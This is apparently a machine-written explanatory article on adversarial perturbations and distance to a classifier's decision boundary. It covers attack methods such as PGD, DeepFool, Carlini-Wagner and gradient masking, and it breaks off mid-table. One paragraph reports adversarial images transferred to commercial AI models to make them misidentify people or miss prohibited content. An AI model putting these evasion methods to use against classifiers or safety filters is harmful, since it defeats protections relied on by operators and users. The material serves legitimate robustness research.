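# Adversarial perturbations and the distance to a classifier's decision boundary

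## Decision boundaries, distance and which way each bound runs

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes the classifier mislabel it, and the changed input is called an adversarial example. The best-studied cases are neural networks that label photographs. Such a network can label almost every picture in a test set correctly and still fail on perturbed copies that a person could not tell from the originals. Researchers first reported this for deep image networks in 2013 and later found the same weakness in malware detectors, language systems and robots.

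A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each label. An adversarial example lies just across a boundary from an input that the classifier labels correctly. For a large network, researchers usually can't compute the exact distance to that boundary. Attack searches, proofs about single inputs, general theorems and experiments all constrain the distance, but many of them give only an upper bound or only a lower bound, and it is easy to confuse the two.

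### Scores, regions and norms

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each. That makes 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1. The list is a point x in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The network computes one raw score, or logit, for each class, and its prediction f(x) is the class with the highest logit. The logit margin is the difference between the two highest logits.

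A label's decision region is the set of inputs that receive that label. The decision boundary is where the top-scoring label changes, so two classes tie for first place there. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) points out that if every logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant, each region is a polyhedron with flat faces. Most image networks are more complicated, and many are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative values with zero and leave positive values unchanged. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (Singla and Feizi, 2019) shows that each input to such a network lies in a polyhedron within which the network acts as a single linear function. The boundary is flat within each of these pieces and can bend from one piece to the next.

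The size of a change depends on the norm, the rule for turning a list of changes r into one number. The ℓ2 norm, ‖r‖₂, is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm, ‖r‖∞, is the largest change to any one coordinate. Work on sparse changes also uses the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, and ℓ0, the number of coordinates that change. The choice of norm matters a great deal in high dimensions. Digital images usually store each colour value in 256 steps. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by eight of these steps, or 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, gives an ℓ∞ norm of about 0.03 and an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives 1 in both norms. The first change is therefore larger in ℓ2 but about thirty times smaller in ℓ∞.

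Boundary distance is the size of the smallest change that alters the prediction:

distance(x) = min ‖r‖ over all r with f(x + r) ≠ f(x).

For images, x + r must normally also be a valid picture, with every value between 0 and 1. Any change in the predicted label counts, even if the search aims at one particular wrong class.

### The linear case

With two classes and a linear score, there is an exact formula. Let the classifier give one label when w·x + b is positive and the other when it is negative, where w is a list of weights, b is a constant and w·x is the sum of the products of matching entries. Adding r to the input changes the score by w·r, so r has to cancel the whole score to reach the boundary. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the change in score to ‖w‖₂ times ‖r‖₂, and a step directly along or against w attains that limit. In the ℓ∞ norm the limit is ‖w‖₁ times ‖r‖∞, and the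 way to attain it is to shift every coordinate by the same amount, each in its most damaging direction. Hence:

- in ℓ2, distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂
- in ℓ∞, distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁

Take w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4). The score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. Since ‖w‖₂ = 5, the ℓ2 distance is 20/5 = 4, and the shortest route is the step (−2.4, −3.2), which lands on the boundary at (0.6, 0.8). Since ‖w‖₁ = 7, the ℓ∞ distance is 20/7, or about 2.86, and the step subtracts 2.86 from both coordinates. These are different steps to different points on the same line. (At the boundary itself the two labels tie, so an actual change of label needs a hair more. The DeepFool algorithm multiplies its final step by 1.02 for this reason.)

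A point can have a large score and still be close to the boundary. Multiplying w and b by ten raises the score in the example to 200 but does not move the boundary. With several classes, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide the gap between the top logit and each other class's logit by the norm of the difference between the two weight lists, and take the smallest result. The class that gives the smallest distance may not be the one with the second-highest logit. A class that trails by 2 points, with a weight difference of norm 1, is at distance 2, while a class that trails by 3 points, with a weight difference of norm 3, is at distance 1.

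The ℓ∞ formula also suggests why images are vulnerable. If all 3,072 weights are +1 or −1, then ‖w‖₁ is 3,072, and changing each value by about 0.0065, less than two of the 256 brightness steps, is enough to reduce a score of 20 to zero. Petersen and Zech (2025) argue more generally in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* that, for a weight vector pointing in a random direction in a high-dimensional space, the change per coordinate that flips the label is very probably tiny compared with the length of x.

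For a deep network, the formula holds only locally. In a ReLU network, it is exact if the nearest boundary point lies in the same linear piece as the input. Otherwise, finding the distance requires searching other pieces, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of units, and exact verification is NP-complete. This is why almost everything known about the distance in large networks is a bound.

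### Three meanings of "adversarial example"

Boundary distance depends only on the classifier, but an adversarial example is supposed to be a mistake, which requires a standard of correctness. Let c(x) be the true label of x, which for a photograph is roughly the label a person would give it, and let x′ be the perturbed input. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions in the literature, which differ in what they compare with the new prediction f(x′). Under the prediction-change definition, x′ is adversarial if f(x′) ≠ f(x). The error-region definition requires f(x′) ≠ c(x′), meaning that the classifier gets the perturbed input's own true label wrong. The corrupted-instance definition requires f(x′) ≠ c(x), meaning that the new prediction differs from the original input's true label.

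Close to a true class border these come apart. Suppose that a parcel is heavy if it weighs 10 kg or more, but a classifier whose only input is the weight labels parcels heavy from 10.5 kg upwards. Its error set, the set of all inputs that it labels wrongly, runs from 10 to 10.5 kg. The smallest change in weight that reaches an adversarial example is then, in kilograms:

| Parcel | Prediction change | Error region | Corrupted instance |
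|---|---|---|---|
| 10.8 kg | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 9.9 kg | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 10.2 kg (already mislabelled) | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 9.9 kg, with a perfect classifier | 0.1 | none exists | 0.1 |

Adding 0.1 kg to the 9.9 kg parcel makes it truly heavy, but the classifier still predicts "light", so the prediction becomes wrong without changing. Adding 0.6 kg changes the prediction to "heavy", which is correct, yet two of the definitions count this as a successful attack. Under those two definitions, even a perfect classifier has "adversarial examples", because some inputs lie next to its boundary.

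Diochnos and colleagues worked out a case where the disagreement is large. Inputs are random strings of bits, the true rule is "all of these bits are 1", and the learned rule has the same form but may check different bits. If the learned rule checks 100 bits, changing its prediction takes 50 flips on average. But if the true rule involves only five bits, at most six flips will reach an input that the learned rule gets wrong. Because the classifier looks very robust by prediction changes despite being fragile by errors, Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the default.

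All three definitions coincide when the classifier is right about the original input and the true label stays the same throughout the allowed range of changes, because f(x), c(x) and c(x′) are then the same label. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, note that accurate classifiers and small perturbations nearly satisfy both conditions, so the definitions are almost equivalent in practice. Larger perturbations can break the second condition, since some of them change what a picture shows. Petersen and Zech guard against this by requiring that the original and perturbed inputs belong to the same true class, and that the classifier be right about the first and wrong about the second. They prove that when the classifier and the truth are both linear, such an example exists whenever the true border is farther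 from x than the classifier's boundary is, so a short distance to the classifier's boundary is a defect only where the true border is farther away.

### Upper and lower bounds on one input

The distance is the size of the smallest change that alters the prediction, so the size of any change that alters it is an upper bound. In the linear example, changing the prediction by altering only the first coordinate takes a step of 20/3, or about 6.67. This is an upper bound on the ℓ2 distance, which is 4.

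A lower bound on the distance requires a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation below a stated size, the certified radius, changes the prediction for that input. In the linear case, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is the certificate because it shows that no step shorter than 4 reaches the boundary. The step (−2.4, −3.2), which has length 4, gives the matching upper bound. For networks, the lower and upper bounds rarely match.

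Suppose an attack, meaning a search for adversarial perturbations, finds one of length 0.9 for some image. The image's distance to the decision boundary is then at most 0.9. If a better attack finds one of length 0.5, the upper bound drops to 0.5. A certificate of radius 0.3 adds a lower bound, so the distance is between 0.3 and 0.5. If a third attack tries perturbations up to length 0.4 and finds no adversarial one, the interval is still 0.3 to 0.5. A failed attack gives neither an upper nor a lower bound, because it may have missed an adversarial perturbation, in this case perhaps one of length 0.35.

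Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, showed how misleading a failed attack can be. A model may resist an attack because few adversarial examples exist nearby, or because they exist but are hard for the attack to find, which the paper calls obscurity. One published defence, which passed ImageNet photographs through a denoising network before classifying them, kept 75% accuracy under the attack used in its original evaluation. Uesato and colleagues reduced this to 0% by using a stronger search with the same limit on the perturbation.

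### From distances to robust accuracy

Most published evaluations report a percentage over a test set instead of distances. They fix a perturbation budget ε, the largest perturbation allowed, such as 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) defines it, is the share that it still labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget.

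The distances of the individual inputs fix this number completely. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write robust accuracy at budget ε as the fraction of test inputs whose smallest misclassifying perturbation is larger than ε. An input that the classifier already mislabels needs no perturbation, so it counts as zero here, however far it lies from the boundary. Five invented inputs show how the bounds carry over:

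| Input | Certified radius | True distance | Smallest perturbation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (mislabelled) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| E | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Share above a budget of 1.0 | 0% | 20% | 40% |

Clean accuracy is 80%. At a budget of 1.0, the true robust accuracy is 20%, because only input E is farther than 1.0 from the decision boundary. The attack gives an estimate of 40% because it missed the adversarial perturbations of D shorter than 1.0. The certificates guarantee no robust accuracy at this budget. Attacks therefore give an upper bound on robust accuracy, as they do on distance, and stronger attacks tighten it.

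Papers on attacks nevertheless often state that an attack yields a *lower* bound, by which they mean a lower bound on the error rate. In the table, the attack finds errors on 60% of the inputs, while the true error rate under perturbation is 80%. Every success is a proven error, and any errors the attack missed can only raise the rate. Uesato and colleagues mean this when they write that any adversary gives a valid lower bound on the true adversarial risk, the average loss under the worst allowed perturbation. Certificates instead give an upper bound on the error rate and lower bounds on distance and robust accuracy.

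Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, found the exact adversarial error rates of several small networks that read handwritten digits. One of them mislabelled 1.89% of the unmodified test images. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, projected gradient descent, a standard attack that climbs the model's loss in small steps without leaving the budget, found errors on 4.11%. The best earlier certificates put the error rate at no more than 5.82%. An exact solver then determined whether each test image could be misclassified within the budget, which gave an error rate of 4.38%. The attack missed far more errors on a network of the same design trained for a budget of 0.4. It found errors on 39.22% of the test set when the exact figure was 48.98%, a shortfall of almost a tenth of the test set. Tjeng and colleagues found that the attack was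 far more likely to miss an adversarial example when an input's true distance to the decision boundary was close to the budget.

When an evaluation uses several attacks, Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, recommends taking the worst result for each input first and averaging over inputs afterwards. Averaging first can understate the error rate. For example, if ten attacks each fool the classifier on a different tenth of the test set, even the worst attack gives an error rate of only 10%, but the demonstrated error rate is 100% because every input is fooled by one of the attacks. For distance, the same rule means keeping the shortest successful perturbation for each input, whichever attack produced it.

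Robust accuracy at a single budget also shows only what fraction of the inputs have distances above that budget. Plotted against ε, robust accuracy starts at clean accuracy and falls each time the budget reaches another input's distance. The area under this curve equals the average distance, which is 0.6 for the five inputs above. A second model with all five distances at 0.6 would have the same average, but it would score 100% at a budget of 0.5, where the first model scores 40%, and 0% at a budget of 1.0, where the first scores 20%. Real models also change order as the budget changes. Scionis and colleagues varied the budget around the one used by RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. On CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking, and on ImageNet all ten models moved by at least two places in the ℓ∞ ranking.

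## The first experiments on nearby misclassified inputs

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) were the first to search deep image networks for the nearest misclassified input, and they coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Many researchers had assumed that a small enough change to a picture would not affect a good network's prediction, because the picture would still show the same thing.

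### The minimal-distortion search

For an image x and a chosen wrong label l, Szegedy and colleagues wanted the smallest change r, in the ℓ2 norm, that makes the network give x + r the label l while every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. This is hard to search for directly, because a label either changes or doesn't, and an unchanged label gives no hint of how close the attempt came. They therefore minimised a smoother quantity:

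c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

The loss is small when the network assigns the label l with high confidence, and c sets how heavily the length of r is penalised. If c is large, the best r is close to zero and the label stays the same, while a small c lets the image reach the label l but may leave r longer than necessary. Szegedy and colleagues varied c to find the point where the label only just changes. At each value they ran box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that keeps every pixel within its permitted range and estimates the curvature of a function from its recent slopes.

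This procedure would find the exact answer if the loss were convex. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the search can stop at a local minimum and miss a shorter solution elsewhere. The nearest decision boundary may also lead to a label other than l. Both errors can only make r too long, so the resulting figures are upper bounds on the distance to the boundary. Later results confirmed that they were too high. On one small network for handwritten digits, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the 2013 method needed perturbations averaging 0.25 times the length of the image, while DeepFool needed 0.20.

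Most of the measurements in the 2013 paper come from MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 values. One network with two hidden layers made no errors on its training images and mislabelled 1.64% of the test images. The changes found by the search reduced the network's accuracy on the training images to 0%, with an average distortion of 0.058. Distortion here is the square root of the average squared change per pixel. Multiplying it by 28, the square root of 784, gives an average ℓ2 length of about 1.6.

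Random changes did far less damage even when they were much larger, so the direction of a change mattered much more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 17 times the size of the adversarial distortion. The digits were hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

The weakness also appeared in a linear classifier and on larger images. The linear classifier, which had a test error of 7.4%, misclassified inputs after an average distortion of 0.062, almost the same as for the deeper network. For AlexNet, a large network that labels photographs, the average over 64 examples was 0.0065, or less than two of the 256 brightness steps. AlexNet gave the label "ostrich" to every altered photograph that Szegedy and colleagues printed.

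### Transfer between models

Szegedy and colleagues also tested whether a perturbation made for one network would fool another. They split the MNIST training set into two halves with no images in common and trained three networks. Networks A and B learned from the first half but had different layer sizes. Network C had the same design as A but learned from the second half. The table shows the error rates on test images, with sizes given as root-mean-square distortion:

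| Change to the test images | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Perturbations made for A, size 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise, size 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Perturbations made for A, lengthened to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise, size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At their original size, the perturbations made network C misclassify only 5.9% of the images, though this was more than double the rate for random noise. A minimal perturbation stops just past the boundary of the network it was made for, so a second network with a slightly different boundary will often still classify the image correctly. Enlarging the perturbations without changing their directions raised C's error rate to 43%. C and the network the perturbations were made for shared no training images, yet their boundaries lay close to the data in some of the same directions.

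Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples were not merely the result of overfitting to one model or training set. One explanation they suggested is that these examples form "pockets" of extremely low probability, which a test set almost never hits but which are spread so densely that one lies near virtually every image. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every real number even though a real number drawn at random is almost certainly irrational.

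Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned this comparison into a classifier meant to tell positive numbers from negative ones. It gets every irrational number right and every rational number wrong. It is almost always right on randomly drawn numbers, yet each of them has misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to it. Tanay and Griffin point out that this doesn't explain why training would give a network such a strange rule.

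### An earlier line of work in security

Deliberate evasion of classifiers was already an established subject before the 2013 experiments. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) traces it back to 2004, when researchers fooled linear spam filters by altering the text of emails. The closest parallel to the 2013 experiments is *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared in 2013 and went online four years later. It covers small neural networks and support vector machines (SVMs), which choose a boundary with a wide margin between two classes.

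Unlike Szegedy and colleagues, Biggio and colleagues fixed a limit on how much an input could change and looked for the input within that limit that the classifier would most confidently mislabel. They reasoned that a small shift in the decision threshold could easily stop an attack that only just crosses the boundary. They used a form of projected gradient descent to lower the classifier's "malicious" score step by step.

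Biggio and colleagues mainly tested their attack on a detector of malicious PDF files that counted about 100 keywords in each file. Removing content can break a PDF, so the attack could only add keywords. Adding 5 to 10 was almost always enough to evade a linear SVM. They also tried the attack without access to the detector's internals, by training a substitute on just 100 files labelled by the real detector and attacking the substitute. The resulting files evaded the real detector only slightly less often, so the attack transferred between models here too.

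The neural networks at first seemed much more robust than the SVMs. However, the networks' scores were almost flat far from the boundary, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that steered the search towards regions with many legitimate files, and the search succeeded far more often. The initial failures were therefore due to a weakness in the search rather than a large distance to the boundary.

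### The fast gradient sign method and the argument from linearity

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, rejected the idea of pockets. They argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. This led them to a much cheaper attack, the fast gradient sign method, which changes an image in a single step:

r = ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

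The gradient shows, for each pixel value, whether raising it would increase or decrease the loss. The method moves every value by exactly ε in the direction that increases the loss, regardless of the size of the effect. It needs only one gradient computation, whereas L-BFGS needs many. For a linear classifier with two classes, this step is the optimal ℓ∞ step.

On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, the method produced an error rate of 99.9% on a linear classifier and 89.4% on a deeper network. The deeper network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. But the perturbations were large, since changing all 784 pixel values by 0.25 gives an ℓ2 length of 7, more than four times the average that Szegedy and colleagues had found for their network. The method showed how easily networks fail, but it was a poor measure of the distance to the decision boundary, and stronger attacks soon gave tighter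 upper bounds on that distance.

The argument from linearity starts with that optimal step, which shifts a linear score by ε‖w‖₁. If all n weights have the same size m, the shift is εmn. For a CIFAR-10 image, n is 3,072, and with ε = 8/255 the shift is about 96m. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is εm√n, or about 1.7m.

The aligned change is therefore about 55 times as effective as a random change of the same size. To match it, a random change would have to alter each value by about 1.7, which is more than the whole range from black to white. This explains why adversarial perturbations and noise have such different effects, without assuming pockets of misclassified inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues extended the argument to deep networks, reasoning that designers choose nearly linear components, such as ReLUs, to make training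 easier.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also reports more direct evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets, spread among other inputs as finely as the rational numbers are among the reals. The experiment moved one MNIST digit steadily along the fast gradient sign direction and recorded the network's logits. The logits changed in nearly straight segments, and the predictions were wrong over a wide, continuous stretch of the line. Tiny pockets would have produced isolated errors.

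Linearity could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. If a perturbation only needs the right general direction, and different models learn similar weights from similar data, a perturbation that harms one model will often harm another. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by giving a linear classifier the adversarial examples that had fooled a deep network. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A third model, which behaves much less linearly because its units respond only near particular points, agreed with the deep network in 54.3% of the cases where both were wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that linear behaviour did not explain all of the shared mistakes.

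### The boundary-tilting reply

Tanay and Griffin objected that the score also grows with the number of inputs. If the shift and the score both grow in proportion to n, adding pixels does not bring the boundary closer in relative terms. They trained linear SVMs to tell 3s from 7s, first on the original MNIST images and then on versions enlarged to 200 by 200 pixels. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took an ℓ2 perturbation of 4.6 for the original images and 31 for the enlarged ones. Both come to about 0.16 per pixel, although the enlarged images have about fifty times as many pixels.

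Whether the objection holds depends on how the weights relate to the images. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the pixel values, the score typically grows only as √n, more slowly than the shift, as in Petersen and Zech's argument about random weight vectors. If each pixel carries some of the difference between the classes and the weights match that difference, the score grows in proportion to n, as fast as the shift. Enlarging a digit is an example of the second case because it mostly repeats existing information. The experiment therefore refutes the claim that high dimension is enough by itself, but it is weaker evidence about images whose extra pixels contain new detail.

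Tanay and Griffin also constructed a problem for which even a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs has no adversarial examples. Each image was 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half was entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear SVM learned to ignore the noise and to weight all the pixels on the right about equally. Moving an image to the SVM's boundary requires turning the whole right half mid-grey, a change of 0.5 in the ℓ∞ norm, at which point a person couldn't tell its class either.

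Their own explanation concerns directions in which the data hardly vary. Suppose every example of one class is at (1, 0) and every example of the other is at (−1, 0). A classifier with the score x₁ separates them, and each point is at distance 1 from its boundary. The score x₁ + 10x₂ gives the same labels, because x₂ is always zero in the data. But its boundary is tilted, so each point is now at distance 1/√101, or about 0.1, and the shortest route to the boundary runs almost entirely along x₂. In the linear formula, the extra weight leaves the scores of the data unchanged but makes ‖w‖ about ten times larger.

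Real data vary at least slightly in most directions, so tilting the boundary usually changes some labels, but perhaps very few. In one of Tanay and Griffin's examples, the variance in one direction is a millionth of that in the other. Tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle then changes only 0.2% of the labels, while the typical distance to the boundary falls to about a sixth of what it was.

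They suspected that overfitting causes the tilt. When they replaced 5% of the images in the black-and-white problem with pure noise and forced the SVM to fit every training image, its boundary tilted by 97% of a right angle, and barely perceptible perturbations could make it misclassify images. With regularisation, which penalises such exact fitting, the tilt was only about 3%. Less regularisation also meant more tilt on MNIST. But one of their results fits the overfitting explanation badly. After a standard rescaling of the pixels, a regularised SVM had a tilt of 95% and a test error of 1.2%, well below the earlier 2.7%, so a strongly tilted boundary can evidently still generalise well.

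Tanay and Griffin also argued that linear classifiers have a milder form of the problem, because fooling them on MNIST takes visible changes, whereas invisible changes fool deep networks on photographs. This comparison varies both the data and the model. When Szegedy and colleagues kept the data the same, it took almost equal distortions to fool the linear classifier and the deeper network.

### Which claims later work kept

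The basic finding still holds for networks with ordinary training. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report a CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The 0% figure is exact because attacks can only overestimate robust accuracy.

The idea that adversarial inputs lie in small pockets has less support. Serban and colleagues cite work that found the adversarial regions to be relatively large and continuous, although random noise seldom lands in them. Linearity is still a partial explanation. If networks were linear within the perturbation budget, one gradient step would work as well as many, but Salvatore and colleagues point out that attacks with many steps work better, which suggests that curvature also matters. Boundary tilting has mixed support. In one study that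 Serban and colleagues describe, removing the input features that varied least barely improved robustness. There is still no agreed explanation, as both Salvatore and colleagues and Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, acknowledge.

Perturbations made on one model can still fool others, but how often depends on the models and the task. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) made perturbations using only publicly available image models, then tested the altered images on commercial systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In hundreds of attempts to make six such systems misidentify people or overlook prohibited content, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across systems and tasks. By contrast, *Off the Rails* (2026) reports almost no transfer between driving systems with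 different architectures, and only partial transfer within one family of designs.

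## Attack algorithms: upper bounds on the distance

An attacker wants to cause a confident mistake with a small change to the input, but these two goals conflict. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) divides attacks into two families by how they handle this trade-off. A fixed-budget attack searches for the worst mistake it can cause with a change no larger than a limit ε. If it succeeds, the distance to the decision boundary is at most ε. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change that causes any mistake, and the size of the change it finds for each image is an upper bound on that image's distance.

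An invented example shows how both kinds can miss the nearest error. Suppose a classifier with two inputs computes the score 1 − x₁²/9 − x₂². It gives one label where the score is positive, which is inside an ellipse, and another label outside. The boundary points nearest to the input (2, 0) are (2.25, 0.66) and (2.25, −0.66), at an ℓ2 distance of 0.71. The boundary point directly to the right of the input, (3, 0), is at distance 1.

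### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard fixed-budget attack. Most researchers use the version in Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. For the ℓ∞ norm it works as follows:

1. Start from the image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
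3. Move each value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that is now more than ε from its original or outside the range from 0 to 1. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

With ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01, a pixel that began at 0.50 and has reached 0.525 would move to 0.535, and the projection would reduce it to 0.53. The fast gradient sign method is the special case of a single step of size ε. In the ℓ2 norm, the step follows the gradient itself instead of its signs, and the projection shortens the whole perturbation to length ε if it is longer.

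In the ellipse example with an ℓ2 budget of 0.8, a PGD search starting at (2, 0) moves only along the horizontal axis, because the gradient points along it at every step. The search ends at (2.8, 0), where the score is still 0.13 and the label is unchanged, even though adversarial examples exist within the budget. A search that starts slightly above the axis drifts upwards and ends near (2.25, 0.76), outside the ellipse. This is why attackers usually run PGD from several random starting points.

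Mądry and colleagues ran projected gradient descent from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were almost equal, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other attack based on gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that their experiments could not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss.

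PGD can estimate distances if the attacker repeats it with different budgets and keeps the smallest one that changes the label. Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, found that the PGD versions in one popular library keep going after the label has changed and use up the whole budget. The resulting examples are adversarial, but their perturbations are larger than necessary. Siedel and colleagues instead took small steps and stopped as soon as the label changed.

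### DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack

DeepFool repeatedly applies the distance formula for linear classifiers. It replaces the network with the linear function that has the same scores and slopes at the current point. It then computes the distance to each other class's boundary under this approximation and moves straight to the nearest one. If the label has not changed, it repeats the calculation from the new point.

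For the ellipse, the score at (2, 0) is 5/9 and the slope is 4/9, so the first step has length (5/9) ÷ (4/9) = 1.25. It lands at (3.25, 0), outside the ellipse, and the search stops. The upper bound of 1.25 is valid but 77% larger than the true distance. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that this greedy procedure is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

DeepFool found much smaller perturbations than a single gradient step did. For GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, its average perturbation was 0.19% of the image's ℓ2 length. The fast gradient sign method needed 4.7%, about 25 times as much. On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool roughly matched the search that Szegedy and colleagues had used (2.3% against 2.4%), but it took about a second per image instead of more than 50.

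Carlini and Wagner's attack, from 2017, returns to the idea of minimising one combined quantity. In its ℓ2 form, for an image with true class y, that quantity is

‖r‖₂² + c · max(logit of y − highest other logit, 0)

The second term is positive while the true class leads and zero once another class has caught up. From then on only the length counts, so the search shortens the perturbation, moving it back towards the boundary. As in the 2013 search, the attack has to try several values of c to balance the two terms. This makes it slow. Cinà and colleagues report that most implementations take 10,000 steps by default and repeat the run for different values of c.

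The main change from the 2013 search is the use of logits instead of cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which depends on probabilities computed from the logits. If the true class's logit leads the others by 40, the other classes have a combined probability of around 10⁻¹⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds away when calculating the probability of the true class. The gradient of the cross-entropy then becomes exactly zero and a search that follows it cannot move, but the difference between two logits still has a usable gradient.

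### Newer minimum-norm attacks and label-only attacks

Later attacks avoid the repeated runs by adjusting the budget during a single search. *HO-FMN* (2024) describes one of them, Fast Minimum-Norm, which alternates between moving the perturbation along the gradient to produce an error and shrinking the budget whenever the current image is adversarial. From (2, 0) in the ellipse, such a search could reduce DeepFool's distance of 1.25 to about 1. It would get no further without a random start, because the gradient always points along the axis.

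Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same limit on computation. For each image, they recorded the shortest perturbation that any implementation had found, and they scored each attack by how close it came to these records. No attack scored 100%, which would mean matching the record on every image and model. In the ℓ2 norm on CIFAR-10, the best attacks scored about 93%, while two versions of DeepFool scored 41% and 32%. Scores depended as much on the code as on the method. One ℓ1 attack scored 91% in its original version and 26% in another library, which used more random restarts and so ran out of computation before trying smaller perturbation budgets. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) also warns that robustness figures are particularly sensitive to an attack's settings and implementation.

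Some attacks need only the predicted label. The boundary attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published in 2018, starts from an input that the classifier already labels differently, often far from the original. It then moves towards the original, keeping only steps that preserve the wrong label. HopSkipJump, a later method, makes small random changes to an input at the boundary and uses the resulting labels to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary.

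In the ellipse, a label-only search could start at (2, 3) and repeatedly halve the interval between that point and (2, 0). It would converge to the boundary at (2, 0.745), giving an upper bound of 0.745 without using gradients. On real images such searches need many queries, and if the attacker stops early, the perturbation may still be long. But they always return an upper bound, because they start from a point already across the boundary.

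The searches gave upper bounds of 1.25, 1 and 0.745 on the distance for the same input. All three are valid, and 0.745 is the tightest. The PGD run with a budget of 0.8 failed even though the true distance is 0.71, so its failure gives no bound on the distance.

### Gradient masking

Gradient-based searches can fail to find nearby errors because of how a model computes its answer, a problem called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) identifies three ways a defence's design can cause this: some defences include operations with no useful gradient, some make random choices each time they run, and some pass the input through such a long chain of computations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control.

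Thermometer encoding is an example of the first cause. It replaces each pixel value with ones and zeros that show which thresholds the value exceeds, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change to the pixel usually leaves this code the same, so the encoding's gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's output but substituted a smooth ramp when they calculated the gradient. These gradients were slightly wrong but accurate enough to guide the attack. Against randomised defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

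They applied these methods to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine claimed to resist attackers with full access to the model, and none came with a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially, within the limits on the attacker that each original paper had set. Four of the six had the following accuracies under attack, at the same budget before and after:

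| Defence | Original evaluation | Athalye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
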